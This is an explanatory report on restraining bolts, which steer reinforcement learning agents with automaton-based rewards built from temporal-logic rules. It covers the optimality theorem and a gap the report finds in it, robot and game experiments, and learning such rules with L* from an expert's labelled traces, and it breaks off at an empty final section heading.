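# Giuseppe De Giacomo's restraining bolts in imitation learning and robotics

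## How a restraining bolt works

A restraining bolt steers a learning agent by giving it extra reward when the history of events satisfies a written rule. The bolt has its own sensors and needs no access to the agent's inner workings. Giuseppe De Giacomo, Luca Iocchi, Marco Favorito and Fabio Patrizi, then all at Sapienza University of Rome, introduced the idea in 2018. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) supplied the theory for the later work with robots and imitation. The name comes from Star Wars, where owners fit a small cylinder to a droid to limit what it can do, according to the franchise's databank entry *Restraining Bolt*. Unlike the fictional device, the real one blocks no action and works only through reward.

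### Rewards that depend on history

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions yield the most reward. The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of the next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each transition. The agent knows the states and actions but learns about the probabilities and rewards only by acting. It tries to learn a policy, which assigns actions to situations, that maximizes the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards reduced by a discount factor γ. Every MDP has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, and common algorithms such as Q-learning and Sarsa rely on this.

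Many instructions do not fit the model because they require a non-Markovian reward, which depends on the history as well as the current state and action. For example, if a robot must serve each guest exactly one drink, the reward for a delivery depends on earlier deliveries.

The bolt's sensors detect fluents, which are facts about the world that are true or false at each moment. The sequence of fluent readings from one run is a trace. The designer writes rules about traces in LTLf, a temporal logic for finite traces with operators such as "next", "until", "eventually" and "always", or in its extension LDLf, which can also express any regular expression. Every formula in either logic has an equivalent deterministic finite automaton (DFA), a machine with finitely many states that reads the trace one step at a time, changes state as it reads, and accepts the trace if it finishes in an accepting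 state. The automaton's current state therefore captures everything in the past that matters to the rule. Building the automaton can require a lot of computation, since the number of states may grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

Formally, a restraining bolt is a set of fluents together with a list of pairs (φ₁, r₁), …, (φₘ, rₘ), where each φᵢ is an LTLf or LDLf formula over those fluents and rᵢ is the reward for satisfying it. The agent's features and the bolt's fluents describe the same world but need not overlap. Both take their values from that world as the agent acts, so nobody has to specify how they relate, which a classical approach based on logical reasoning would require.

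### One step of the loop

Suppose the agent is in state s, the automata are in states q = (q₁, …, qₘ), and the agent takes action a. The world changes. The agent's sensors extract a new agent state s′ from it, and the bolt's sensors extract a new set of fluent values ℓ′. The bolt feeds ℓ′ to each automaton, which moves to a new state q′ᵢ. For every automaton that is now in an accepting state, the bolt pays the corresponding rᵢ. The combined reward is

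R⁺(q, s, a, q′, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + Σ rᵢ,

where R is the agent's original reward and the sum runs over every i for which q′ᵢ is accepting.

The agent receives this reward, its own new state s′ and the new automaton states q′, but never the fluents. De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Restraining bolts for Reinforcement Learning agents* that one extra variable, such as an integer, is enough to hold the encoded automaton state, and that the same variable can be used for any bolt.

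The agent then learns as though it faced an ordinary MDP whose states are the pairs (q, s), so it can use any standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The main theorem of the 2019 paper is that an optimal policy for this MDP is also optimal for the original problem, in which the agent may base each choice on the whole sequence of pairs so far.

In the working implementation, an episode ends when the automaton accepts, when it enters a failure state from which no formula can come true, or when the agent has used all its allowed actions. A special fluent, Done, can mark the end of a game, so that the agent is rewarded for a formula only then. The bolt also gives part of the reward early, as the automaton progresses (reward shaping), because an agent that got nothing until it satisfied the whole rule would learn slowly.

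### Three columns of bricks

De Giacomo and his coauthors usually illustrate the bolt with the Atari game Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The agent observes the paddle's position and the ball's position and direction, and earns a reward for each brick it hits. The bolt requires the agent to finish the columns from left to right. The agent may knock bricks out of column 2 early, as long as it does not remove the last of them while column 1 still has bricks.

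The 2019 bolt had one fluent per brick. De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues (2020), in *Imitation Learning over Heterogeneous Agents with Restraining Bolts*, simplified this to one per column, and WhiteMech's *Transfer Learning over Heterogeneous Agents with Restraining Bolts*, a page of experiments from De Giacomo's research project, works with three columns. Let c1 be true at the moment when column 1 loses its last brick, and likewise c2 and c3. If "none" stands for a step at which no column falls, the rule in LDLf is

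`⟨none*; c1; none*; c2; none*; c3⟩ tt`

The part in angle brackets is a regular expression: any number of uneventful steps, then column 1, and so on. The final "tt" means "true" and adds no further demand. The automaton has four progress states and one failure state:

```
          c1           c2           c3
 --> (0) -----> (1) -------> (2) -------> ((3))
      |          |            |          accepting
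      | other    | other      | other
      v          v            v
     [            4: failure            ]

 When no fluent is true, the state stays the same.
```

If the bolt reads none, c1, none, c2, c3 during a game, the automaton goes through states 0, 1, 1, 2 and 3, and the agent receives the bolt's reward. If column 3 is cleared right after column 1, the automaton goes from state 1 to state 4 and the episode ends without that reward.

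The agent needs the extra integer because the right bounce can depend on which columns are already cleared. Suppose column 2 has one brick left and the paddle can bounce the ball to either that brick or column 1. Hitting the brick ruins the game if column 1 still stands (state 0), but is the right move if column 1 is gone (state 1). The paddle and ball look the same in both cases, so a policy based on them alone has to choose the same bounce. The integer distinguishes the two cases without adding the state of individual bricks to the policy's input.

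### A gap in the optimality theorem

The proof of the theorem first merges agent and bolt into one process over pairs (s, ℓ) of agent state and fluent values, assuming that each action induces a probability distribution over the next pair. It then adds the automaton states q, which turns the history-dependent rewards into ordinary ones and gives an MDP over triples (q, s, ℓ). Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi had shown in 2018 that this conversion produces an equivalent problem. Because the agent cannot see ℓ, the proof then eliminates it by showing that the value of a triple never depends on ℓ.

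Here the argument is very short. The new automaton state q′ follows from q and the new fluents ℓ′, so nobody needs the old ℓ to compute it. Hence, according to the proof,

P(q′, s′, ℓ′ | q, s, ℓ, a) = P(q′, s′, ℓ′ | q, s, a).

The premise is correct, but the equation does not follow from it. The current fluents are irrelevant to q′ once ℓ′ is known, but they may well influence ℓ′ and s′. The equation also requires the next fluents and agent state to be independent of the current fluents given q, s and a. The theorem does not state this condition.

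The following counterexample is original to this report. Any first action brings the agent to two closed doors, and at that moment a fair coin toss determines which one is unlocked. The result is a fluent that never changes afterwards. The agent's features indicate only that it is at the doors. It can try the left door or the right. Trying the locked door has no effect, while trying the unlocked one opens it and ends the episode. The rule is "eventually a door is open", with reward 1, and the agent has no other rewards. The automaton needs two states, "not yet" and "open".

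The rule never mentions the coin, but the setting allows it as a fluent. According to a footnote in the paper, one can enlarge the fluent set arbitrarily so that the transition probabilities make sense. The footnote adds that only fluents occurring in the formulas play an active role, but in this case the coin's role is decisive.

While the doors stay shut, the agent observes the same pair, "not yet" and "at the doors". A policy that maps this pair to an action tries the same door forever, and half the time that door is locked. A policy with memory tries left, then right, and always succeeds by the second attempt. The table gives the expected reward, discounted from the agent's arrival at the doors; a success on the first try is not discounted.

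| Policy | Expected reward | At γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Same door every time | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| Fresh coin toss at each try | 1/(2 − γ) | 0.91 |
| Left first, then right | (1 + γ)/2 | 0.95 |
| Observes the hidden bit | 1 | 1.00 |

A policy that uses only the current pair can do no better than toss a coin at each try, and for every γ strictly between 0 and 1 this does worse than the policy with memory. The paper's reduced policies are deterministic, so they stay at 1/2.

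The pair has no fixed transition probabilities. "Left" works with probability 1/2 on the first try, 0 after a failed left and 1 after a failed right. The process over pairs is therefore not an MDP, so the usual guarantees for Q-learning or Sarsa no longer apply.

Breakout does not strictly meet the missing condition either. Where the ball goes next depends on which bricks remain, and neither the ball's position nor the count of finished columns determines that. The agents in the experiments still learned the left-to-right rule, so the gap is probably harmless in that game, but it means the theorem does not guarantee that their policies are optimal.

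*Learning Reward Machines* (2021) comes close to this point but does not raise it as an objection to restraining bolts. It studies reward machines, automata that emit rewards as they change state, for agents that observe only part of their world. It calls a machine "perfect" if the current observation, machine state and action predict the next observation and reward as well as the entire history does. It proves that, with a perfect machine, an optimal policy based only on the current observation and machine state is optimal overall. Perfection in this sense is essentially the condition the bolt theorem lacks. One of the paper's examples shows why correct rewards are not enough. Pressing a button makes a cookie appear in one of two rooms, and the agent sees only the room it is in. A machine that gives a reward of 1 for each cookie eaten gets every reward right but does not record where the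 cookie might be. The perfect machine needs four states to track whether there is a cookie and what the agent has learned about its location.

*Markov Abstractions for PAC Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markov Decision Processes* (Ronca, Licks and De Giacomo, 2022) gives a general treatment of processes whose histories reduce to finitely many states "while preserving the dynamics", and shows that an agent can learn such a reduction as it goes. An automaton built from the rule alone keeps the parts of the history that matter for the rule, but may lose others that affect the dynamics.

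Two later designs avoid much of the problem. *Pure-Past Action Masking*, by Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues including De Giacomo, includes the current truth values of all fluents mentioned in the formulas in the learner's state. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, by Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, makes the fluents a function of the agent's own state and action. This gives the agent access to all the relevant information, but the bolt no longer observes the world independently.

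### Compliance and the size of the reward

Even where the theorem holds, an optimal policy need not obey the rule. De Giacomo and colleagues state that they do not guarantee compliance during or after training, because a bolt may contain any formula over any fluents, including one the agent cannot satisfy. Verifying that a learned policy complies would require modelling how the agent's actions affect the fluents, which the bolt was meant to make unnecessary, and then applying a technique such as model checking. Elsewhere in the paper, though, they expect that with enough training the policy will generally satisfy the rule. During training, the agent discovers the rule partly by breaking it and receiving no reward. In *Preemptive Restraining Bolts* (2023), Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues write that the original bolts change only the reward, "hence providing no safety guarantees".

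De Giacomo (2018) had already answered three questions about these matters in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, the slides of the October talk. He said that the agent's features and the bolt's fluents need not be related in any particular way for the agent to learn an optimal policy, and that the agent will comply as far as it can. He also said that this policy is not the same as one learned with access to all the features, because the agent cannot act on fluents it does not see. In the two-doors example, this is the difference between 1 and 0.95. Finally, he said that the policy will not necessarily satisfy the rule, but that if it does not, no policy could.

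This last assurance goes too far. In the two-door example, a policy that always complies exists, but the reduction to current pairs misses it. The assurance can also fail in a fully observed world if the bolt's reward is too small. In Breakout, the agent is rewarded for breaking bricks regardless of the order in which it clears the columns. If the quickest way to clear the wall breaks the rule, the bolt's reward has to outweigh the time lost by obeying, and discounting reduces that reward. A reward of 10 that arrives after 500 steps is worth about 6.1 at the start with γ = 0.999, the value the authors used, and less than 0.07 with γ = 0.99.

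The 2019 paper says that scaling the bolt's rewards requires knowing only the order of magnitude of the agent's original rewards, and it calls the choice of scaling factor "out of the scope of the paper". In practice, the designer picks a number and tries it. Neufeld and colleagues consider this reliance on manually selected rewards one of the original bolt's weaknesses, and propose an algorithm that computes the penalties instead.

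## One bolt on different agents: the AAAI 2020 paper and the robot scenarios

A bolt's rule refers only to the bolt's own fluents, so a designer can attach the same bolt to agents that move and sense in different ways. De Giacomo, Iocchi, Favorito and Patrizi tried bolts in four simulated settings, three of them with two kinds of agent, and presented the work at ICAPS 2019, a conference on automated planning and scheduling. In April 2020, De Giacomo and colleagues published a four-page summary at AAAI, a large general AI conference. It appeared in the Sister Conference Track, for research already presented at related conferences, and refers readers to the ICAPS paper for the proof of the main theorem. The only substantial addition is results from a Minecraft-like game, which the ICAPS paper had mentioned but not shown.

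### The experiments

The table combines the runs from both papers. The score column gives the result of full compliance.

| Setting | Agent | Rule | Full score | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, 4×6 bricks | Moves and fires | Clear the columns from left to right | All columns | 5 minutes |
| Breakout, 4×5 bricks | Moves only | Same | All columns | 1 hour |
| Sapientino, 5×7 grid | Omnidirectional | Visit two cells of each color, colors in a fixed order | 14 visits | 3 minutes |
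| Sapientino, 5×7 grid | Differential drive | Visit all three cells of each color, colors in a fixed order | 21 visits | 1 hour |
| Minecraft-like grid | Omnidirectional | Complete ten tasks, with no misplaced actions | 10 tasks | 5 minutes |
| Minecraft-like grid | Differential drive | Same | 10 tasks | 15 minutes |
| Cocktail party | Service robot | One drink and one snack per guest, no alcohol for minors | 4 deliveries | 3 minutes |

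In Breakout, the agent that can fire straight up clears a column by standing under it. The other agent has to steer a bouncing ball, and it got twelve times as much time for a smaller wall. In the grid worlds, the omnidirectional agent steps up, down, left or right. The differential-drive agent, like many wheeled robots, moves forward or backward and has to turn to change direction.

In each Minecraft task, the agent collects resources and uses tools in a set order. One task from WhiteMech's later experiments is to get iron, get wood, then use the factory. The agent observes only its position and heading. It has no inventory, so its only record of what it has collected is the automaton state it receives from the bolt.

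All the agents learned with n-step Sarsa. This algorithm keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in state s, where the state here includes the automaton's. After each stretch of n steps, it moves the estimate for the first step toward

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ),

which is the discounted reward the agent actually collected plus the current estimate for the point it reached. De Giacomo and colleagues set n to 100, with γ = 0.999, and had the agent pick a random action one time in five (ε = 0.2). The large n suits bolts. A reward for finishing a sequence can arrive long after the choices that earned it, and with n = 100 one update can credit a choice made 100 steps earlier. The authors report that the overall trend of the results does not depend on these settings.

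De Giacomo and his colleagues chose each time limit so that learning would always produce a policy that follows the rule, though generally not an optimal one. The experiments therefore cannot measure a success rate, but they show that simple Python code running on a single thread can learn these rules in a few minutes to an hour. The papers do not report how many times the experiments were run or how much the results varied, and they do not compare the bolt with any other method.

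The published runs also rarely change only the agent. In Breakout the size of the wall changes too, and in Sapientino each agent has a different rule. Other combinations reportedly gave similar results, but the cleanest published test of one bolt on two agents is the Minecraft game, where both agents learned the same ten tasks. The results that the AAAI paper added are therefore more important than their small share of its four pages suggests.

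### Writing a rule for a children's robot

Sapientino Doc is an educational game for children aged five to eight. They use a keyboard on top of a small robot to program its route across a grid, and the robot beeps to mark a visit to a cell. They aim to visit cells that belong together, such as a colored animal, its color and the first letter of its name. The simulated version has three cells for each of seven colors, so 21 of the 35 cells are colored.

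In the 2018 talk, De Giacomo and colleagues gave this agent just one reward of its own, a penalty for leaving the board. It can learn about colors only from the bolt, which senses whether the robot has just beeped and the color of the current cell.

The rule that calls for two cells per color is harder to write than it sounds. Let bⱼ mean "the robot beeps on cell j of the first color", for j = 1, 2, 3. The LTLf formula in the ICAPS paper has three parts for that color:

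```
1.  no beep  until  (b1 or b2 or b3)
2.  for every j:  always( bj -> next always not bj )
3.  for some j:   always( bj -> next( no beep until bk, for some k other than j ) )
```

Part 1 requires the first beep to be on the right color, and part 2 forbids visiting a cell twice. Part 3 is meant to require a second visit, but as printed it does not, because it needs to hold for only one of the three cells and holds automatically for any cell the robot never visits. A robot that beeps on one cell of the first color and then moves on satisfies all three parts. Changing part 3 to "for some j: eventually (bⱼ and next (no beep until bₖ))" would require the second visit. The agent's score of 14 suggests that the program used a stricter rule than the paper printed. The formula also distinguishes between cells of the same color, which the bolt's two listed features cannot do on their own.

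A correct automaton for this kind of rule can be small. For the harder rule, which requires all three cells of each color, the automaton must track the current color and which of its cells the robot has visited. This takes 51 states: seven unfinished stages for each of seven colors, plus one accepting state and one failure state. The robot has 35 × 4 = 140 combinations of position and heading, so Sarsa must learn what to do in roughly 7,000 situations.

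Training still involves many violations. With five actions and ε = 0.2, about one step in 25 is a random beep, and the chance of getting through 100 steps without one is under 2%. The scores come from separate runs with exploration switched off.

### A robot waiter

In the cocktail party scenario, the robot senses its own position and heading and the locations of drinks, snacks and people. It can move, grasp an item and deliver it, and each completed delivery earns a reward. It cannot recognize individuals and has no memory of earlier deliveries. Without a bolt, it learns to take one item to any guest by the shortest path.

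The bolt senses each guest's identity, age and items received. Its rule is to serve every guest exactly one drink and one snack, and never to serve alcohol to a minor. The authors used two guests and two kinds each of drinks and snacks. Suppose an adult sits at table 1, a child sits at table 2, and the drinks are wine and juice. One run might go like this:

| Event | Robot's information | Bolt's information | Automaton |
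|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Locations of items and people | Nobody has anything | 0 of 4 deliveries |
| Wine to table 1 | Delivery completed | The adult has a drink | 1 of 4 |
| Snack to table 1 | Delivery completed | The adult has a snack | 2 of 4 |
| Juice to table 2 | Delivery completed | The child has a soft drink | 3 of 4 |
| Snack to table 2 | Delivery completed | The child has a snack | Accepts |

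If the robot takes wine to table 2 at the fourth step, it still earns its own delivery reward, but the automaton enters the failure state and the episode ends. The same happens if it takes a second drink to table 1. The automaton needs 16 states to record which of the four deliveries are complete, plus the failure state, and its current state is the robot's only memory. De Giacomo and colleagues report that the robot reached a compliant policy after about one minute of simulation.

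The robot learns that taking wine to table 2 forfeits the bolt's reward, but not that the guest there is a child. This was enough because the guests' positions were fixed. If the guests swapped seats after training, the robot might well serve wine to the child, and the bolt would detect the violation only after the delivery.

Changing the seating between training episodes would teach the robot not to rely on the table, but it still couldn't tell from its observations where the child is. The two-doors example has the same problem, but here the robot can comply by serving juice to both guests. It couldn't do this if the rule required wine for adults.

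### How far this is robotics

The authors designed the system to learn in simulation and then run in the real world. During learning, a simulator computes the effect of each action, and the agent and the bolt read the result through virtual sensors. On a physical robot, real sensors would replace the virtual ones. The authors assume that the simulator covers everything relevant to the task.

For the cocktail party, they built an abstract simulation of a scenario from RoboCup@Home, a competition for household robots. They used the mobile robot simulator Stage with the standard navigation software of ROS, a widely used robotics framework. The robot had a map, and the guests sat at known tables. Neither paper reports a measurement from a physical robot.

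Recognizing the guests would be a particular problem on a physical robot. De Giacomo and his coauthors suggest that the bolt could use a service such as Microsoft's face recognition to identify guests and estimate their ages. In simulation this information can be free of errors, but at a real party the bolt might mistake one guest for another. The automaton could then record the delivery under the wrong name, and the error could last for the rest of the episode. The experiments do not test how well the robot would cope with a false record.

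The scenario comes from work with real robots. Sapienza and the University of Lincoln in England ran a joint RoboCup@Home team called SPQReL, and *RoboCup@HOME 2018* (2018), from Lincoln's robotics center, L-CAS, lists Iocchi on its advisory board. One of the tasks for the team's Pepper robot was to host a cocktail party, according to L-CAS's *Team SPQReL 3rd in RoboCup World Cup Competition*. There is no sign that the robot used a restraining bolt for this task.

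If a restraining bolt has run on a real robot, it was most likely at a demonstration in 2019. The ICAPS programme lists "Foundations for Restraining Bolts - Demonstration" at desk 8 in the evening session of July 13, a few hours after the talk on the main paper. The entry gives only a title and four names. A search turned up no abstract or video of the demonstration, and no report of a bolt running on hardware. The AAAI paper credits its scenarios to both the ICAPS paper and the demonstration, so visitors to the desk probably saw the same simulations. Both papers refer to a project page with code and videos of the learned policies, but neither mentions footage of a physical robot.

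### The rule carries over, the policy does not

When De Giacomo and colleagues put the same bolt on two Breakout agents, both learned to clear the columns in order, "obviously with different policies". One agent's policy is of little use to an agent with different actions. For example, an omnidirectional agent may have learned to step left at a certain point, which a differential-drive agent cannot do.

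The designer can reuse the formulas, the automaton and the bolt's sensors for a second agent, but may have to rescale the bolt's reward. The second agent still has to learn from scratch. In the Minecraft game, the omnidirectional agent's five minutes of training did not shorten the other agent's fifteen.

An agent can also be reused with a different bolt. De Giacomo and his colleagues gave the Sapientino agent the Minecraft bolt without changing the agent's state representation or learning algorithm. They see the separation between agent and bolt as a practical advantage, because a robot can follow a rule about things it has no sensors for, and its builders can keep the robot simple.

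A rule keeps its meaning on a new agent only if it does not count steps. The omnidirectional agent needs one action to reach the cell on its left, while a differential-drive agent facing up needs two, a turn and a move. The Sapientino rules allow any number of steps between beeps, so this difference does not matter. A rule such as "beep on a second red cell within three steps" could be easy for one agent and impossible for the other.

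### Passing on experience as well

An agent can learn from scratch in a fast simulator, but on a robot every trial takes real time and can cause damage. The same group, with Roberto Cipollone, also at Sapienza, addressed this problem in *Exploiting Different Levels of Abstractions for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2021). They proposed training first in a crude version of the world and using the result to guide learning in a more detailed one.

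In their test task, a robot must visit the rooms of an office in order and, if a door is open, go in and interact with anyone inside. This task is similar to a bolt's rule, and an automaton tracks it in the same way. At the coarsest level, the robot jumps between doors and rooms. At the middle level it moves across a grid, and at the most detailed level it has a position and orientation on a plane.

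The designer supplies a function φ that maps each detailed state to a coarse one, for example a position to the room that contains it. After solving the coarse version, the learner knows the value V(φ(s)) of being in each coarse state. In the detailed version, it receives an extra reward for a move from s to s′:

F = γV(φ(s′)) − V(φ(s)).

If the coarse solution assigns a value of 0.5 to a side room and 0.8 to the corridor, then with γ = 0.9 the agent receives a reward of 0.72 − 0.5 = 0.22 for stepping into the corridor and 0.45 − 0.5 = −0.05 for staying in the room. These rewards guide the agent long before it first completes the task.

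Extra rewards of this kind can change which policy is best when episodes have a time limit, because an agent gains by being in a promising place when time runs out. Training two learners on the same experience solves this problem. One receives the extra rewards and chooses the actions, while the other receives only the original rewards and provides the final policy. Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, prove that the second learner converges to an optimal policy even if the coarse model is poor, provided its algorithm can learn from actions chosen by another policy.

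A poor model does slow learning down. In a navigation task with eight rooms, ordinary Q-learning did not converge in a reasonable time, while the guided learner reached the optimum, even with connections added to the coarse map that did not exist in the detailed world. These results are averages over ten runs, which makes them firmer evidence than the earlier bolt experiments. The office task used a simulated mobile base with continuous position and speed, and guidance from the grid level helped there too.

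The layered method passes on more than a bolt does, but it requires more from the designer. It needs a mapping φ between states at every level, though not between actions, and it relies on the levels describing the same task in the same place. A bolt needs no state mapping and can move between agents whose state descriptions have nothing in common.

The 2023 paper leaves a robotic application with "low-level perception and control" to future work. In the journal version, *Exploiting robot abstractions in episodic RL via reward shaping and heuristics* (2025), Cipollone, Favorito and colleagues report experiments in "several complex robotic domains". The abstract does not specify whether any involved a physical robot.

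## Building a bolt from an expert's behaviour

Every bolt described so far needed a designer who could write down the rule. In their ICAPS 2020 paper, De Giacomo and colleagues start from an expert that can carry out a task and tell its good runs from its bad ones, but cannot state the rule. A second agent, the learner, has to reproduce the expert's behaviour. The learner may have different actions and sensors, which would make a log of the expert's states and actions meaningless to it. The proposed solution is to watch the expert through a bolt's sensors, infer an automaton from the recordings, and attach a bolt containing that automaton to the learner.

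### Inverse reinforcement learning and its ambiguity

The usual way to learn a goal from behaviour is inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for a numerical reward function that would make the observed behaviour optimal. An agent trained on that reward then imitates the expert. In the classical setting, the learner and the expert must share states and actions, because the reward is a function of them. For example, a reward for firing under column 1 is useless to a Breakout agent that cannot fire.

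De Giacomo and his coauthors also object that many reward functions explain the same behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterized the set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal. That set always includes the reward that is zero everywhere, under which every policy is optimal. Choosing among these rewards is hard because two that differ for a single state and action can produce very different behaviour.

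Learning an automaton avoids the numerical optimization but not the ambiguity, because infinitely many rules agree with any finite set of labelled traces. Similarly, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, call inferring a reward machine from a policy "ill-posed" because several machines can make the same policy optimal. The result therefore depends heavily on which traces the method receives and how it handles traces outside that set.

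### From recorded runs to a new bolt

The method has five steps:

1. The expert acts, and the bolt's sensors turn each run into a trace of fluents.
2. The expert labels each run good or bad, which sorts the traces into two sets.
3. A program searches for an automaton that accepts every good trace and rejects every bad one.
4. The automaton becomes a new bolt, with a reward on its accepting states.
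5. The learner trains with this bolt exactly as it would with a handwritten one.

The automaton does not represent actions, so the learner only has to be able to bring about the same events as the expert. In the Minecraft game, the expert teleports to the iron in one action, while the learner has to turn and walk there, but the bolt records "iron" in both cases. The two agents must share the same fluents, because the bolt has to detect the same facts when the learner acts as it did when the expert acted.

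WhiteMech deletes every step at which no fluent is true, so a long Sapientino run shrinks to a trace such as red-green-blue. The finished automaton also ignores these steps, so the learned rule does not depend on how many of them occur. This makes the rule suitable for transfer between different agents, but it means the rule cannot include a deadline.

The fluents must capture enough detail to distinguish good runs from bad ones. The expert has its own view of the world and may judge runs by differences that the bolt's fluents don't capture. Suppose the bolt at the cocktail party sensed drinks but not ages. Serving wine to an adult and serving it to a child would then produce the same trace, labelled good in one case and bad in the other, and no automaton could classify both correctly.

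The experiments do not test how well a real expert would label traces. De Giacomo and colleagues wrote the rule first, trained the expert with it, and labelled each trace by checking it against the formula, which gave them a known answer to compare with. It is also unclear where bad runs would come from in practice, since an expert that always follows a good policy produces few of them. They might come from the expert's own training.

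### L* and the simulated teacher

The third step uses L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* learns an automaton from a teacher's answers to two types of question. A membership question is whether a particular trace is good. An equivalence question is whether a candidate automaton is the right one. If it is not, the teacher returns a counterexample, which is a trace the candidate misclassifies. If the teacher knows the target, L* finds it in time polynomial in the size of the smallest correct automaton and the length of the longest counterexample.

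The expert cannot be this teacher. Its runs are over before the questions begin, and it does not know the automaton. De Giacomo and colleagues therefore simulate a teacher from the recorded traces:

- Asked about a trace, it answers "no" if the trace is on the bad list and "yes" otherwise.
- Asked about a candidate, it answers "yes" if the candidate accepts all the good traces and rejects all the bad ones. Otherwise it returns a recorded trace that the candidate gets wrong.

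The authors acknowledge that this could accept everything the data do not forbid, and mention random answers for unlisted traces as another option. They wanted the automaton to generalize beyond the recorded runs. An automaton that only memorized the good traces would also fit the data, an example of what the survey *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (2025) calls overfitting. L* builds small candidates first, and the authors expect small automata to be less selective and generalize better.

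They ran L* with LearnLib, an open-source Java library. Frohme, Howar and Steffen (2025), in *LearnLib*, describe a setup with a two-stage equivalence test. The first stage checks a candidate against a fixed set of traces. If the candidate passes, the second stage systematically generates further tests and runs them on the system itself. The simulated teacher has no second stage because no expert is available to answer further tests.

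### A run on red, green and blue

In one Sapientino task, the robot must visit red, green and blue in that order, with no bad beep or wrong color in between. WhiteMech gives red-green-blue as the only good trace and lists three examples of bad ones: the empty trace, blue, and red-green-green. The run below uses only these four traces. Both the run and its analysis are original to this report. The experiment's full list of bad traces was presumably longer, so its automaton probably differed from the one in this run.

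L* keeps a table of the teacher's answers and treats two traces as the same state if the answers for them, and for certain continuations of them, match. It starts with the empty trace and the three single colors. The teacher answers "no" to the empty trace and to blue, which are on the bad list, and "yes" to red and green, which are not. Any trace that extends red by one color also gets a "yes". Two states are enough to explain these answers, a rejecting start state and an accepting state. Blue keeps the robot in the start state, red or green moves it to the accepting state, and no color moves it back. This first candidate accepts every trace that contains red or green.

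The teacher checks it against the four traces. It correctly accepts red-green-blue and rejects the empty trace and blue, but it also accepts red-green-green, which the teacher returns as a counterexample. L* adds this trace and its beginnings to the table and finds that its two states lump together traces with different futures. Red and red-green both get a "yes", for example, but one more green is fine after the first and bad after the second. The empty trace and red-green-green both get a "no", but adding blue gives a "no" for the first and a "yes" for the second. Two new columns separate these cases:

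| Trace so far | Stop here | Add blue | Add green | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | no | no | yes | A |
| Red | yes | yes | yes | B |
| Red, green | yes | yes | no | C |
| Red, green, green | no | yes | yes | D |

All the other traces in the table match one of these rows, which gives the second candidate:

```
 state    accepts?    after red    after green    after blue
   A        no            B             B              D
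   B        yes           B             C              B
   C        yes           B             D              B
   D        no            B             B              B
```

Red-green-blue goes to B, then C, then back to B, which accepts. The three bad traces end in A, D and D, which reject. The teacher therefore approves the candidate, and the run ends.

The approved automaton accepts "red" alone, "green" alone, and "red, red, red". A bolt built from it would reward the robot for a single beep on a red cell, and if the episode ends at that point, as in the working implementation, the robot never gets to green or blue. More work on the same data could not fix this. L* queries "red" in its first round, and every candidate it builds is consistent with all the answers it has received, so every candidate will accept "red" unless "red" is put on the bad list.

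The good trace has no influence on this run because both candidates happen to accept it. L* would produce the same four states without it. The automaton's prohibitions all come from the list of bad traces.

### Why the procedure stops, and how many bad traces it needs

L* is guaranteed to work only if the teacher's answers are consistent. The simulated teacher does not know the target, but its answers are consistent because they all fit the rule of accepting every trace except those on the bad list. The membership answers follow this rule by definition. A counterexample is either a bad trace that the candidate accepted or a good one that it rejected, and both are errors under the rule. Each counterexample forces L* to add at least one state, and L* never needs more states than the smallest automaton for the rule, which has five for the Sapientino list, so the run had to end. It ended at four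 because the teacher checks only the recorded traces, and four states already classified those correctly.

The argument fails if the same trace appears on both lists, as in the wine example. The teacher would then reject every candidate, and L* could run forever.

De Giacomo and colleagues write that it is crucial "to have enough good and bad high-level traces", and their poster reports that the expert's traces were "complete enough" in all three games. Neither gives a measure of "enough", and the Sapientino task suggests that it can take many traces. Suppose the bad list contains all 39 bad traces of at most three visits. The first candidate now rejects everything, the good trace is a counterexample, and L* ends with an automaton for "red, later green, later blue". This is much closer to the task, but the robot may visit any other colors along the way. The shortest traces with an extra visit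 have four visits, so they are not on the bad list and the teacher again approves them all by default.

L* would learn exactly the right automaton from a list of all 9,840 bad traces of up to eight visits, provided the teacher always returns the shortest counterexample. It would make membership queries about fewer than 100 of those traces, and the rest would be needed only to check candidate automata. An expert who could answer queries as they arose would therefore need to label far fewer traces than one whose records had to cover every query in advance.

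### Other learners on the same traces

De Giacomo and colleagues stress that any method for learning an automaton or formula from labelled traces could replace L*, and they name two. Heule and Verwer translate the search for the smallest consistent automaton into a SAT problem, which asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a large logical formula. Camacho and McIlraith learn an LTLf formula that all the good traces satisfy and none of the bad ones do. Finding a smallest automaton is NP-complete in general, according to *Inference of Deterministic Finite Automata via Q-Learning* (2025), which is why SAT solvers are used. De Giacomo and colleagues preferred L* because it returns an automaton directly, tries small ones first and has a reliable implementation, though they note that its result may not be the smallest.

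Neither alternative would solve the problem with the four Sapientino traces. The table, worked out for this report, also includes L* with a teacher that answers "no" to every trace not listed as good.

| Method | Rule it finds | A wrong trace it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| L*, "yes" by default | The four states above | Red |
| L*, "no" by default | Red, green, blue in direct succession; a mistake sends the robot back to the start | Green, red, green, blue |
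| Smallest automaton (two states) | An odd number of visits to green | Green |
| Shortest LTLf formula | Blue at some point after the first visit | Red, blue |

Two automata tie for the smallest and several formulas tie for the shortest; the table gives one of each. All four rules fit the data perfectly.

The "no" default comes closest because this task has only one good trace. It would be riskier at the cocktail party, where the robot can make its four deliveries in 24 orders. If the expert demonstrated only a few of those orders, the teacher would classify the others as bad in its answers to L*.

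### Getting the constraint from somewhere else

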